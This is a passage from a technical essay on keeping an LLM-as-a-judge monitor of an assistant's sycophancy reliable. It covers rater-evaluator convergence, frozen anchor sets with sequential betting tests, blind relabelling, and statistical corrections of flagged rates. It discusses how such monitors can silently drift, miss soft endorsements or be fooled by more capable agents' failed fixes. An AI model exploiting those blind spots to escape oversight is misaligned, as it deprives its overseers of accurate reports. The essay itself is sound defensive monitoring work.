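The evaluator can also influence the raters. Suppose people give a certain kind of reply a 4 and the evaluator gives it a 3. Each week, an update moves the evaluator's score halfway towards the raters' score, and the raters, who see the evaluator's reasoning during training, move a fifth of the way towards the evaluator's. After three weeks, both give the reply about 3.7. They agree almost perfectly, but the raters' score has fallen by about 0.3 points only because the evaluator disagreed with them.

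Some mutual adjustment is deliberate, as when Netflix's experts revise the raters' guidelines and retune the evaluator to match. Other people can read and question these revisions because they are written down, whereas gradual convergence through training and feedback leaves no written record.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that checks AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. People and evaluators in this system share most of their feedback. The evaluator and a human reviewer first label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the evaluator's reasoning, then decides. Senior annotators audit a sample of these decisions. The audited examples are later used to test reviewers and compare new versions of the evaluator.

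Luo and Gao's main measure is the net detection rate, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It gives the share of a true change that shows up in the flagged rate, and is 0.85 for the evaluator in the running example. In the first independent audit at Meta, the evaluators' net detection rate was −0.022 for failures that were the AI agent's own fault. They had been in production for over a year, and the measures for individual components had looked acceptable. At that level, the reported rate would barely have responded to any change in the agents' failures.

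The outside audit found a serious fault that the usual checks had missed, as well as faults in the labelling process. On one product, an investigation raised recall (also called sensitivity) for failures caused by missing business information from 0.24 to 0.81. An evaluator recalibrated on labels of the earlier quality would have learned to overlook about three in four of these failures.

Over the next four and a half months, the evaluator's net detection rate rose by 0.17 to 0.55 on all four measures the team tracked, while the reviewers' rose by 0.11 to 0.16. This looks like real improvement and not just convergence, because the auditors provided a separate reference. But the team also revised the guidelines, retrained raters, released new evaluators and changed the audit sample during this time, so Luo and Gao cannot say what caused it.

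The readings then stayed mostly flat for ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the audit reference on every measure. Luo and Gao call the human result "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and advise against reporting any figure for it. The reviewers may have learned the auditors' standard, or the auditors may have begun to confirm whatever the reviewers wrote. Either way, the audit could no longer show whether the reviewers had drifted. This is a warning that a reference can lose its independence, but it is not evidence that the monitor hid a change in the agents' behaviour.

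No published study appears to have measured absorption in a deployed behaviour monitor. Netflix's update process never ran during its live trial, and the PromptOps experiments used fixed human scores, which could not change with the system's behaviour. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers collect expert labels on recent outputs at each major version update. They fine-tune the evaluator if it has become much less accurate, so the evaluator can change at the same time as the system. To compare the old and new versions of the system fairly, the developers would need to score outputs from both with the same evaluator.

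The lack of field studies matters less for moving baselines and flag-only labels, because the loss results from how owners set up the monitor. It matters more for raters' standards, because the loss then depends on how quickly people adapt, and nobody has measured β for a team that labels one assistant's replies for months.

Owners could estimate it themselves. Every few months, they could ask people who have never read the assistant's replies to score 300 current conversations by the launch criteria, while the regular raters score the same ones. The newcomers should also score some launch conversations, to confirm that they apply the criteria as the launch raters did. If the newcomers report a rise of 2.6 and the regular raters report 0.5, the regular raters' standards have shifted by 2.1 points. The owners should then stop automatic updates until they know why. They can check the evaluator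 for the same shift with an anchor set, Li's term for a frozen collection of outputs with frozen human labels.

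## Using frozen labelled examples to find out what changed

An anchor set can expose absorption because the replies in it never change. Suppose the owners kept 200 conversations from launch, along with the launch raters' scores. After 52 weeks in the absorption model with β = 0.1, the raters' sense of normal has risen by about 2.1 points, so the current evaluator gives about 2.9 to a reply that it scored 5 at launch. Since the reply is the same, the drop must come from a change in the evaluator, not the assistant.

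An old reply that scored 1 at launch can't show a drop in scores, because 1 is the lowest score. Most replies in a random sample score 1, so the owners should choose an anchor set with plenty of clear and borderline false endorsements.

### How the sequential test works

The owners could re-score the whole set once a week and compare the averages. Li instead spreads the re-scoring through the ordinary traffic, which can reveal a change within hours. After every fifth item, for example, the software picks one anchor at random and sends it to the current evaluator. The calculation has five steps:

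1. The software compares the evaluator's score y with the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes a rescaled gap: g = (y − h + 1) / 2. If the two match, g is 0.5. If the evaluator scores 0.1 below the label, g is 0.45, so rescaling halves every shift.
2. Before monitoring starts, the launch evaluator scores every anchor. The average of those gaps is the baseline, q.
3. The software places an imaginary bet that the evaluator has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(q − g) after each anchor. The size of the bet, λ, can depend only on earlier anchors. A second stake bets that the evaluator has become more lenient.
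4. The stake measures the accumulated evidence. If the evaluator has not changed, gains and losses balance on average. If it has become harsher, the first stake tends to grow.
5. The alarm sounds when any stake reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities the evaluator scores and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five qualities and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100.

The threshold comes from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a stake starts at 1 and the bets are fair, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. There are ten stakes, one for each direction of change in each of the five qualities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often people check it.

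In an idealised case, every anchor's rescaled gap falls 0.05 below the baseline, which means the evaluator's scores have dropped by 0.1. If the bet stays at 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.05, and the stake passes 100 at the 95th anchor. At one anchor per five items, that takes 475 items, or about eight hours of traffic in the running example. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the stake would rise and fall.

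Because the human labels are frozen, they cancel out when the software compares the current average gap with the baseline. They still make the individual gaps less noisy if the evaluator usually agrees with people, and they let the owners see whether a changed evaluator has moved closer to the launch raters or further away.

An anchor alarm shows that the evaluator changed, but the owners also want to know why the scores on their dashboard fell. A harsher evaluator also lowers the scores of new items, so it can set off the main monitor's alarm before the anchors have supplied enough evidence to set off theirs. Li adds a guard window to allow for this delay. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within the window after the main alarm, the method attributes the fall to the evaluator. If only the main alarm sounds, it attributes the fall to the system. For example, with a window of 300 items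 and a main alarm at item 1,000, an anchor alarm at item 1,200 would lead to a verdict of evaluator change, but one at item 1,400 would fall outside the window and the verdict would be a system change.

### Two evaluator changes on two datasets

Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiments are simulations that replay stored scores for items from two datasets. HelpSteer2 has 1,498 assistant replies that people rated on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. TL;DR has 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four qualities. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, with the change after item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times.

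The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Li made this switch deliberately to stand in for a silent update by a provider. Detection depended heavily on the anchors:

| Anchors in the set | How often the evaluator re-scored one | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
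| 200 | Every 5 items | 100% (60 of 60 runs) | 83% (50 of 60 runs) |

The 7% is unsurprising. Only 900 items followed the change, so re-scoring one anchor every 20 items gave 45 re-scorings. The largest average shift on HelpSteer2 was 0.072, or 0.036 after rescaling. Even if all 45 anchors shifted by 0.036, a bet of 1 would raise the stake to only about 5. Li varied the size of the set and the frequency together, so the results can't separate their effects. Another comparison in the preprint gives the best HelpSteer2 figure as 97% instead of 100%, perhaps because it leaves out runs where the alarm sounded before the change.

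In these runs, the test never attributed the version change to the system, partly because Li's main monitor is one-sided. It gives an alarm only when quality scores fall, and the new version mostly raised them. The owners of a sycophancy monitor worry about a rise instead, so a stricter evaluator would set off a false alarm, and a more lenient one could hide a real increase in sycophancy.

The second change was a better test of attribution. Li kept the same Gemini model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the main alarm. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five items, a wider guard window reduced the number of runs in which the test wrongly blamed the system:

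| Guard window | Wrong on HelpSteer2 | Wrong on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

In half of these runs the replies had also become worse, but Li still counts "evaluator" as the right verdict, reasoning that nobody can trust the main alarm until someone has dealt with the evaluator. This is sensible as long as the owners then check the system again. Otherwise, the verdict could lead them to dismiss a real decline.

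Too few anchors can be worse than none if the owners trust the test's result. Li also tested an artificial drop of 0.25 in the evaluator's scores, with a guard window of 50 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the test wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five items, it made this error in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs. The errors arose because the main monitor accumulated evidence faster than the sparse anchors could. Owners who make their main monitor more sensitive therefore also need to re-score anchors more often.

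Li also tried what the preprint describes as standard industry practice, running a z-test on the recent gaps after each new anchor. When nothing had changed, the z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting test on both. A 5% error rate applies to a single z-test, and this procedure runs up to 240 per stream. After Li tuned it on streams without a change, the older Page–Hinkley test gave false alarms in 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 3% of TL;DR streams, but it caught the version change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

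The full monitoring setup cost about 64% as much as scoring every item with the expensive evaluator. It used a cheap evaluator on every item and the expensive one on 30% of them, and the anchors accounted for about 20 of the 64 percentage points. A cheaper version reduced the 64% to 21% but missed most real declines in the monitored system. The running example already uses a strong evaluator on all 10,000 conversations for about $16 a week, so re-scoring one anchor for every five conversations would add about $3.20 a week.

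### Changes that an average conceals

The betting test tracks average scores, so it can miss large changes in an evaluator that barely affect the average. The average correctness scores from Li's two Gemini versions differed by only 0.008, yet the versions gave different scores to 30% of the replies.

Suppose the anchor set in the running example has 60 false endorsements and 140 other replies. At launch, the evaluator flags 54 of the 60 and 7 of the 140. After an update, it flags 47 and 14. The total is 61 both times, so the average gap is unchanged and the test raises no alarm. But sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.78, and specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. Because false endorsements are much rarer in live traffic than in the anchor set, the weekly flagged rate rises from 8% to about 12%. To catch this, the owners can run one pair of stakes on the false endorsements and another on the other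 replies. This doubles the threshold, from 20 to 40 for a single yes-or-no question, which is a minor drawback.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. The study froze 348 machine-learning research proposals, used 48 of them as anchors, and had successive versions of three open-weight models score them. On the other 300 proposals, Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score 93% of the time. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list more defects in the flawed ones, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad. Judged by its average score alone, it would have looked only more lenient than its predecessor.

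Zhang and Yang also found that anchors can misstate the size of a change. They built half of their anchor set from clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals. On the anchors, a new version of Gemma looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations. On a broader pool of proposals, the difference was only 0.11, which could have been chance. The anchors understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

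An anchor set full of clear and borderline cases helps the evaluator's owners notice a change, but it gives a poor estimate of how the change affects the weekly rate. To estimate that effect, they need to run both versions of the evaluator on the same random sample of live conversations.

### New baselines for approved updates

Deliberate recalibration also triggers the anchor test's alarm. An evaluator updated to flag soft endorsements will flag some anchors that it used to pass, even though the update worked as intended. Each approved version therefore needs a new baseline, which the owners can set by scoring the whole anchor set before the version goes live. An alarm after that points to a change that nobody approved.

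But resetting the baseline after every update creates the same problem as a rolling average. Suppose weekly updates each lower the anchors' scores by 0.02 points on the five-point scale. No single update looks important, but after a year the evaluator is about one point more lenient. The owners should therefore compare each version with the launch evaluator as well as with the version it replaced. The comparison with the launch evaluator shows how much scoring has changed in total, but not whether the change was correct.

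A baseline should also average several scorings of each anchor. In Li's simulations, an unchanged evaluator gave an anchor the same score every time because the software replayed stored scores. Live evaluators are less consistent. When Zhang and Yang had unchanged versions of their models score the same proposals twice, the two rankings differed noticeably. A baseline from one pass therefore contains a small error, which the betting test treats as a permanent shift. With enough anchors, the test could eventually raise a false alarm.

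### Blind relabelling by current raters

Frozen labels cannot show whether the human standard has changed, because they record only what the raters thought at launch. To find out, the owners have to ask their current raters to label the old replies again, without seeing the old labels, the dates or the evaluator's verdicts. Mixing in current replies makes it harder for the raters to guess which ones are old.

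School testing has long used this method. NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States, gives current scorers a pool of answers from a previous assessment and compares their scores with the original ones. Even the original raters would not have agreed perfectly with each other, so NCES, the statistics agency responsible for the tests, advises that agreement across years should be close to the earlier agreement between raters. Agreement should approach 100% on a simple two-point maths question, while 60% is acceptable on a complex writing task with a six-point scale.

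The direction of the disagreements can reveal more than their number. Suppose two independent panels label a random sample of 300 conversations at launch and disagree on ten, with five disagreements in each direction. A year later, the current raters relabel the same conversations and also disagree with the first panel on ten. The overall agreement rate is unchanged, but in nine of the ten disagreements the first panel passed a conversation that the current raters flag. If the standard had not moved, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about one time in 50.

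This reasoning assumes a random sample. If the owners picked anchors because the launch raters had flagged them, some of those flags were mistakes. A second panel applying the same standard would reverse them, so the current raters would look more lenient than they are. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that analysts of rescored tests commonly assume the wrong sampling model. Owners with a hand-picked anchor set can avoid the problem by having a second panel label it at launch and later comparing that panel's reversals with the current raters' reversals.

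Trained raters may keep a fairly steady standard. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that maths scoring stayed relatively stable from one administration to the next, while scorers became slightly stricter on short English answers. The total effect on students' results was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points. The company sells test scoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and judging an essay against a detailed scoring guide is different from deciding whether an assistant was too agreeable. Still, the result suggests that the adaptation in the absorption model is not inevitable.

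If relabelling shows that the standard has moved, the owners still have to decide whether the raters had a good reason for the change.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

Each comparison below holds something fixed so that a difference has fewer possible explanations:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Launch replies, scored by the launch evaluator and the current one | The replies | The evaluator changed |
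| This week's replies, scored by the launch evaluator and the current one | The replies | How much of this week's rate comes from the evaluator change |
| Launch replies and this week's replies, both scored by the launch evaluator | The evaluator | The cases or the behaviour changed in a way the launch evaluator can recognise |
| Launch replies, with their launch labels and with blind labels from current raters | The replies | The human standard changed |
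| Replies from the launch assistant and the current one to the same launch messages, labelled blind in one batch | The messages and the raters | The assistant's behaviour changed |

These comparisons can resolve the puzzle from the running example, in which agreement fell from 94.8% to 91.8% and a change in the cases, the behaviour or the standard gave exactly the same weekly figures:

| What moved | Launch replies that the current evaluator flags | This week's replies that the launch evaluator flags | Launch replies that current raters object to | Current assistant's replies to launch messages that the same raters object to |
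|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8% | 8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | 8% | 8% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Standard | 8% | 8% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Evaluator | 11% | 8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

If the raters' standard moved, they object to more of the old replies as well as the new ones. If the assistant's behaviour changed, they object more often only to the current assistant's replies. If the cases changed, every figure matches its value at launch even though people object to 6.5% of this week's replies, so the difference must come from users' new messages.

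The launch evaluator flags nothing unusual in any row because it cannot detect soft endorsements. It would have flagged a change if the assistant had endorsed twice as many false claims in the old wording. Scoring new outputs with an old evaluator takes little effort and is worth doing, but unchanged scores do not prove that the assistant's behaviour is the same.

In practice, several changes often overlap, and small samples make the percentages imprecise. To make the comparisons, the owners also need the launch evaluator, which a provider may have withdrawn, and saved copies of both the original messages and the replies.

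Replaying a long conversation is harder than resending one message, because the user's later messages responded to what the old assistant wrote. Luo and Gao use a language model to play the user. This simulated user has to express everything the original user wanted and add no new requests, but it can rephrase messages when the conversation goes differently. It could also distort the comparison, so they require checking that repeated runs with an unchanged agent give stable results. For sycophancy, the owners should also check that the simulated user pushes back as insistently as the original did, because an assistant may hold firm against a milder user.

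### Anchors that age, leak or miss new cases

An anchor set goes out of date as users, features and the policy change. Li suggests refreshing it periodically with labels that follow the current standard, but leaves open how and when. If the owners replaced the whole set at once, they could no longer compare results with those from launch, because they couldn't tell whether a change in the average came from the evaluator or from the new anchors.

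It is safer to add a dated block and keep the old ones. Suppose the owners add 40 emails to doctors nine months after launch. The current raters label them, along with 40 launch anchors mixed into the same batch. If the raters agree with the anchors' launch labels about as well as a second launch panel did, the owners have some assurance that the new labels follow the launch standard. The current evaluator then scores the new block to set a baseline for it, and the owners report each block's results separately. They can drop a block when it no longer matters, such as when the company removes a feature, but they should record the date and the reason.

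Similarly, when NAEP staff encounter new kinds of answer, they add notes to the scoring materials explaining how they applied the guide, so that scorers in later years can apply it the same way. An anchor set for a behaviour monitor should include notes like these, particularly on borderline replies, because a label alone does not record why the raters chose it.

Anchors become less reliable as a test when someone uses them to improve the evaluator. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes modifying an evaluator and retesting it on the same expert-labelled set after each change, until agreement with the labels stops improving or matches agreement between people. This is a reasonable way to develop an evaluator, but each round favours changes that suit that set, so high agreement on it may not carry over to other outputs. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues check each weekly sample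 for a loss of agreement, then add it to the labels for tuning. The check is sound because each sample is new, but the same texts can't serve as anchors afterwards.

Luo and Gao avoid some of this by keeping a separate static set to test new releases, alongside the audited examples they regularly renew. They also add unannounced examples with known answers to the raters' ordinary work. Owners who do this should not use the same examples for blind relabelling, because a rater who has already learned the official answer may repeat it from memory. It would then look as if raters still applied the old standard when they did not.

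An evaluator may also have seen public anchors in its training data. Zhang and Yang took their proposals from conference submissions, and the newer Qwen model could identify 29% of them, compared with 12% for the older one. The two versions' scores differed more on proposals the models recognised, but those proposals were also older and better rated, so recognition may not have been the cause. Private conversations are a better source of anchors if the provider does not train on them.

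A well-kept anchor set can still miss a loss of agreement that comes from new outputs, because an unchanged evaluator will score the anchors as before if only the incoming cases change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, by Jiapeng Li (2026), who did not write *Who Drifted*, measured how large this missed loss can be. The study had three fixed evaluators judge solutions to 250 software problems from 35 coding agents, and used automated tests to determine which solutions worked.

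The evaluators' mistakes depended heavily on which agent had written the fix. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 7.5% of the failed fixes from one agent and 95% of those from another. On the same problems, all three evaluators accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents more often than from the less capable half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. In one upgrade, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8 and 9.6 points according to two of the evaluators.

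Jiapeng Li later found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding system on the same problems. The tests are an imperfect standard, and the study shows an association without establishing that greater capability caused the mistakes. Its figures also can't be used to predict what would happen with sycophancy. But a more capable assistant could plausibly write false endorsements that are harder to recognise. No collection of launch replies would reveal that, so the owners would find out only by having people label a random sample of the new assistant's replies.

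## Correcting the reported rate instead of the evaluator

The monitor's owners can also use labels from a random sample to correct its weekly rate without changing the evaluator. They estimate from the labels how much the evaluator's mistakes distort the rate, then remove that distortion from the figure they report.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

As before, let p be the true rate. For any yes-or-no evaluator:

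flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At launch, the evaluator in the running example flags 8% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%, which is the true rate.

Some months later the evaluator flags 10.5%, and the dashboard shows a rise of almost a third. New labels show that sensitivity is still 0.90 but specificity has fallen to 0.92, perhaps because a warmer tone now triggers more mistaken flags. The corrected rate is 0.025 / 0.82, or about 3.0%, so false endorsements have become rarer. If the owners had used the error rates from launch, they would have got 6.5%, which is more misleading about the trend than the uncorrected rate.

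Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It works only if the evaluator does better than guessing, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. The formula divides by the net detection rate, so with a rate as close to zero as Meta's −0.022, it would have produced a meaningless estimate.

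When a behaviour is rare, mistaken flags distort its measured rate far more than missed cases do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a policy. If the true share is 0.1%, a language model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content roughly doubles the measured share. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the rate of mistaken flags reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, that ratio is already more than six tenths, so the owners should correct from the first week.

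### When the correction beats human labels alone

The owners have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labels, and a random sample of 300 conversations contains only ten or eleven false endorsements. If the evaluator catches nine of ten in the sample, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98. With everything else fixed, the corrected rate then ranges from 3.2% to 5.5%.

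Specificity seems to be known much more precisely than sensitivity, because the sample has about 290 ordinary conversations, but errors in specificity change the corrected rate more. Plausible specificities from 0.92 to 0.97 give corrected rates from zero to 5.7%.

If people have to label 300 conversations, the owners could simply report the share that people object to. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the evaluator's corrected rate is more precise than that share, given the same number of labels. They assume that the evaluator can score as many outputs as needed at almost no cost, so the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes only from estimating the evaluator's error rates.

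If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected rate can have lower variance than the human rate only if both exceed about 0.85. At 0.90, it has lower variance when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a behaviour as rare as 3.5%, both would have to be about 0.97. With the running example's evaluator, the corrected rate would have lower variance only at true rates between about 8% and 87%. At 3.5%, it has about twice the variance of the human rate.

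Lee and colleagues also tested real evaluators on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None of the seven models had high enough sensitivity and specificity, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. In their summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they write that no evaluated judge is in the favourable region yet. That is true for Chatbot Arena, but they report in an appendix that GPT-4.1-mini qualified on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Whether an evaluator qualifies therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so owners need to measure their own.

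### Prediction-powered inference

The formula wastes information. It uses the 300 labels only to learn the evaluator's error rates, and ignores how many false endorsements people found in a random sample of this week's conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a method that uses the labels more directly:

estimated rate = evaluator's flagged share of all conversations + average of (human label − evaluator's label) in the random sample

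A flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the evaluator flags 8% of the week's conversations. In the sample of 300, it flags 25 and people object to 11. The average difference is (11 − 25) / 300, or −4.7 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 8% to 3.3%. The same calculation works for average scores on a five-point scale.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many samples, however poor the evaluator is. For this to hold, the labelled conversations must be a random sample of the ones the rate covers, and the evaluator must not have learned from their labels. An evaluator that had memorised the 300 verdicts would show no error on them, so the correction would be zero and the monitor would report 8%.

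Owners who also recalibrate the evaluator can meet the second condition by using each week's labels to correct that week's rate before releasing the labels to the update software.

In the running example, this basic version is still less precise than human labels alone. People object to 3.5% of conversations, but they disagree with the evaluator on 5.2%, so the average difference varies more by chance than the human rate does. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the evaluator less weight:

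estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all conversations − flagged share of the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. The best value here is about 0.38. In the sample above, people objected to 3.7% and the evaluator flagged 8.3%, slightly more than the 8% it flagged overall. The sample therefore probably contained slightly too many false endorsements, so the tuned estimate is lower, at 3.5%.

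Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples and an imperfect evaluator, the basic version is always more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction when both use the same random labels. The tuned version is at least as precise as either, and also at least as precise as human labels alone, since λ can be zero. Their formulas give these results for the running example:

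| Method | Human labels | Typical chance error in the weekly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 300 from this week | 1.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 300 from this week | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 300 from this week | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 300 from this week | 0.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3,600 from twelve weeks | 0.5 points |

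With tuning, 300 labels are worth about 440. The gain is modest because the evaluator raises many mistaken flags.

As the last row shows, if a fixed evaluator's error rates stay constant, the owners can pool labels from many weeks to estimate them, then apply those estimates to this week's flagged share. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased when the behaviour becomes more or less common, as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference does not have this property. If the owners reused the average difference from launch in a week when the true rate had doubled to 7%, they would report about 6.5%. The owners can also use old labels with a newly updated evaluator, but only if it re-scores those conversations and was not trained on them.

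Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with human labels for a random tenth of each set. They calculated 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true figure in nine samples out of ten. The intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the basic method, and 76 to 96 for the sensitivity and specificity correction. With only 40 to 50 labels, even the narrowest intervals were too wide for most purposes. In some comparisons, the uncorrected evaluator's intervals never contained the true figure. The lowest true rate in their separate simulations was 10%, so the large-sample formulas may be less reliable when a week's labels contain only ten real cases.

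### Spending labels where the cases are

The owners can find more false endorsements for the same money by using the evaluator's score to choose which conversations to label. If they label 150 of the 800 flagged conversations and 150 of the 9,200 that passed, they will find about 59 real cases among the flags, instead of the ten or eleven in a purely random sample.

About a fifth of these 300 conversations are false endorsements, but the sample over-represents flagged conversations, so the owners must weight each label by the number of conversations it represents. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents about 5.3 conversations, and each passed one represents about 61. The 59 confirmed flags therefore represent about 315 conversations, or 3.1% of the total. If people also find one false endorsement among the passed conversations, the estimate rises to 3.8%.

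The typical chance error falls from 1.1 points to 0.6, about half that of a random sample of 300. Sensitivity remains poorly known because it depends on the rare misses. A week with no misses gives an estimate of 1.0 and a week with one miss gives 0.84, so the owners would still have to combine several weeks to estimate it reliably.

It is easy to label too many flagged conversations and too few passes. If they labelled 280 flagged conversations and only 20 passes, each labelled pass would stand for 460 conversations, and a single miss would add 4.6 points to the estimated rate. The typical error would be 1.3 points, larger than for a random sample.

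Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern. Pinterest samples content with a probability that depends on its views and on a risk score from other safety models, then weights each item by the inverse of that probability. In production, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

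Pinterest also adds a small constant to every item's weight, so that even content with a very low risk score has some chance of selection. A behaviour monitor needs the same safeguard, because if nobody labels conversations that scored 1, no weighting can account for the false endorsements among them. Pinterest uses the same sampling scheme to choose the cases on which people check the language model's labels, because a convenient test set can give the wrong error rates.

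Another approach is to have people label the cases the evaluator is least sure about. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show that this can give valid estimates from far fewer labels. But according to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. For example, an evaluator might pass soft endorsements with complete confidence, so people would see few of them. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this problem by having software learn how strongly to follow the uncertainty scores.

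For a team with 300 labels a week, an even split between flags and passes is simpler and gives much of the benefit. It also keeps the selection probabilities fixed. Most methods for correcting evaluators assume that earlier verdicts do not influence which cases people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Owners who adjust the sample as labels arrive therefore need specialised versions of these methods.

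### Correction or recalibration

Correcting the reported rate fixes the total but not the individual flags. About 480 of the 800 conversations flagged each week are still flagged by mistake. That hardly matters if the owners only want to know whether false endorsements are becoming more common. But if staff read every flagged conversation, or the company withholds flagged replies from users, the evaluator itself has to improve.

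The owners can combine the two approaches by recalibrating the evaluator to improve its flags and correcting each version's rate with fresh labels. Every corrected rate then estimates the same quantity, the share of conversations that the current raters would object to, so an update to the evaluator need not break the trend. A better evaluator also makes the corrected rate more precise. If recalibration cut mistaken flags from 5% of ordinary conversations to 2%, the tuned method's typical error would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 percentage points.

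Owners who rely on old error rates take a greater risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its confidence intervals allowed for uncertainty in the measured error rates, but the correction assumed those rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs. That may be reasonable for a single collection of reviews, but a monitor's owners have to assume it across months of new users, features and versions of the assistant.

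In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator's error rates differ between the models it marks. Two evaluators marked answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to exam-style questions. On biology, one evaluator's net detection rate was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Such a mismatch distorts the corrected rate more when the evaluator is weaker. If specificity is one point lower than the owners think, the corrected rate in the running example is off by about 1.1 points. With a net detection rate of 0.3, it would be off by more than three points.

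A new version of the assistant is therefore a good reason to start a fresh pool of labels. Until the pool is large enough, the owners can use prediction-powered inference, which needs only the current week's sample.

Human labelling is still needed when the flagged rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an evaluator that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in transaction agents. If such an evaluator flags nothing, the formula will normally return zero, even though the evaluator may be missing failures. Only independent human labels can show how many failures there are.

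Fresh labels still carry any change in the human standard into the corrected rate. If raters begin to object to soft endorsements, the corrected rate rises from 3.5% to 6.5% even though the assistant has not changed. In the absorption model, the corrected severity after a year is 2.0, the same as a recalibrated monitor would report.

Unlike recalibration, correcting the reported rate keeps the fixed evaluator's own figure of 4.1, which follows the launch standard, available. If the owners plot the correction alongside the corrected rate, they can see that it has grown from zero to −2.1 points. Recalibration alone makes the same adjustment inside the evaluator, where nobody sees it unless they re-score anchors. If the correction keeps growing while a fixed evaluator's anchor scores stay the same, a blind relabelling is due.

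## Reviewing and recording changes to an evaluator

Owners who change the evaluator itself need to keep a record that other people can check. An evaluator is auditable if an outsider with access to the owners' files can do four things:

1. Reproduce an old verdict.
2. See what changed between two versions, and why.
3. Identify who approved the change.
4. Tell whether a trend crosses a change.

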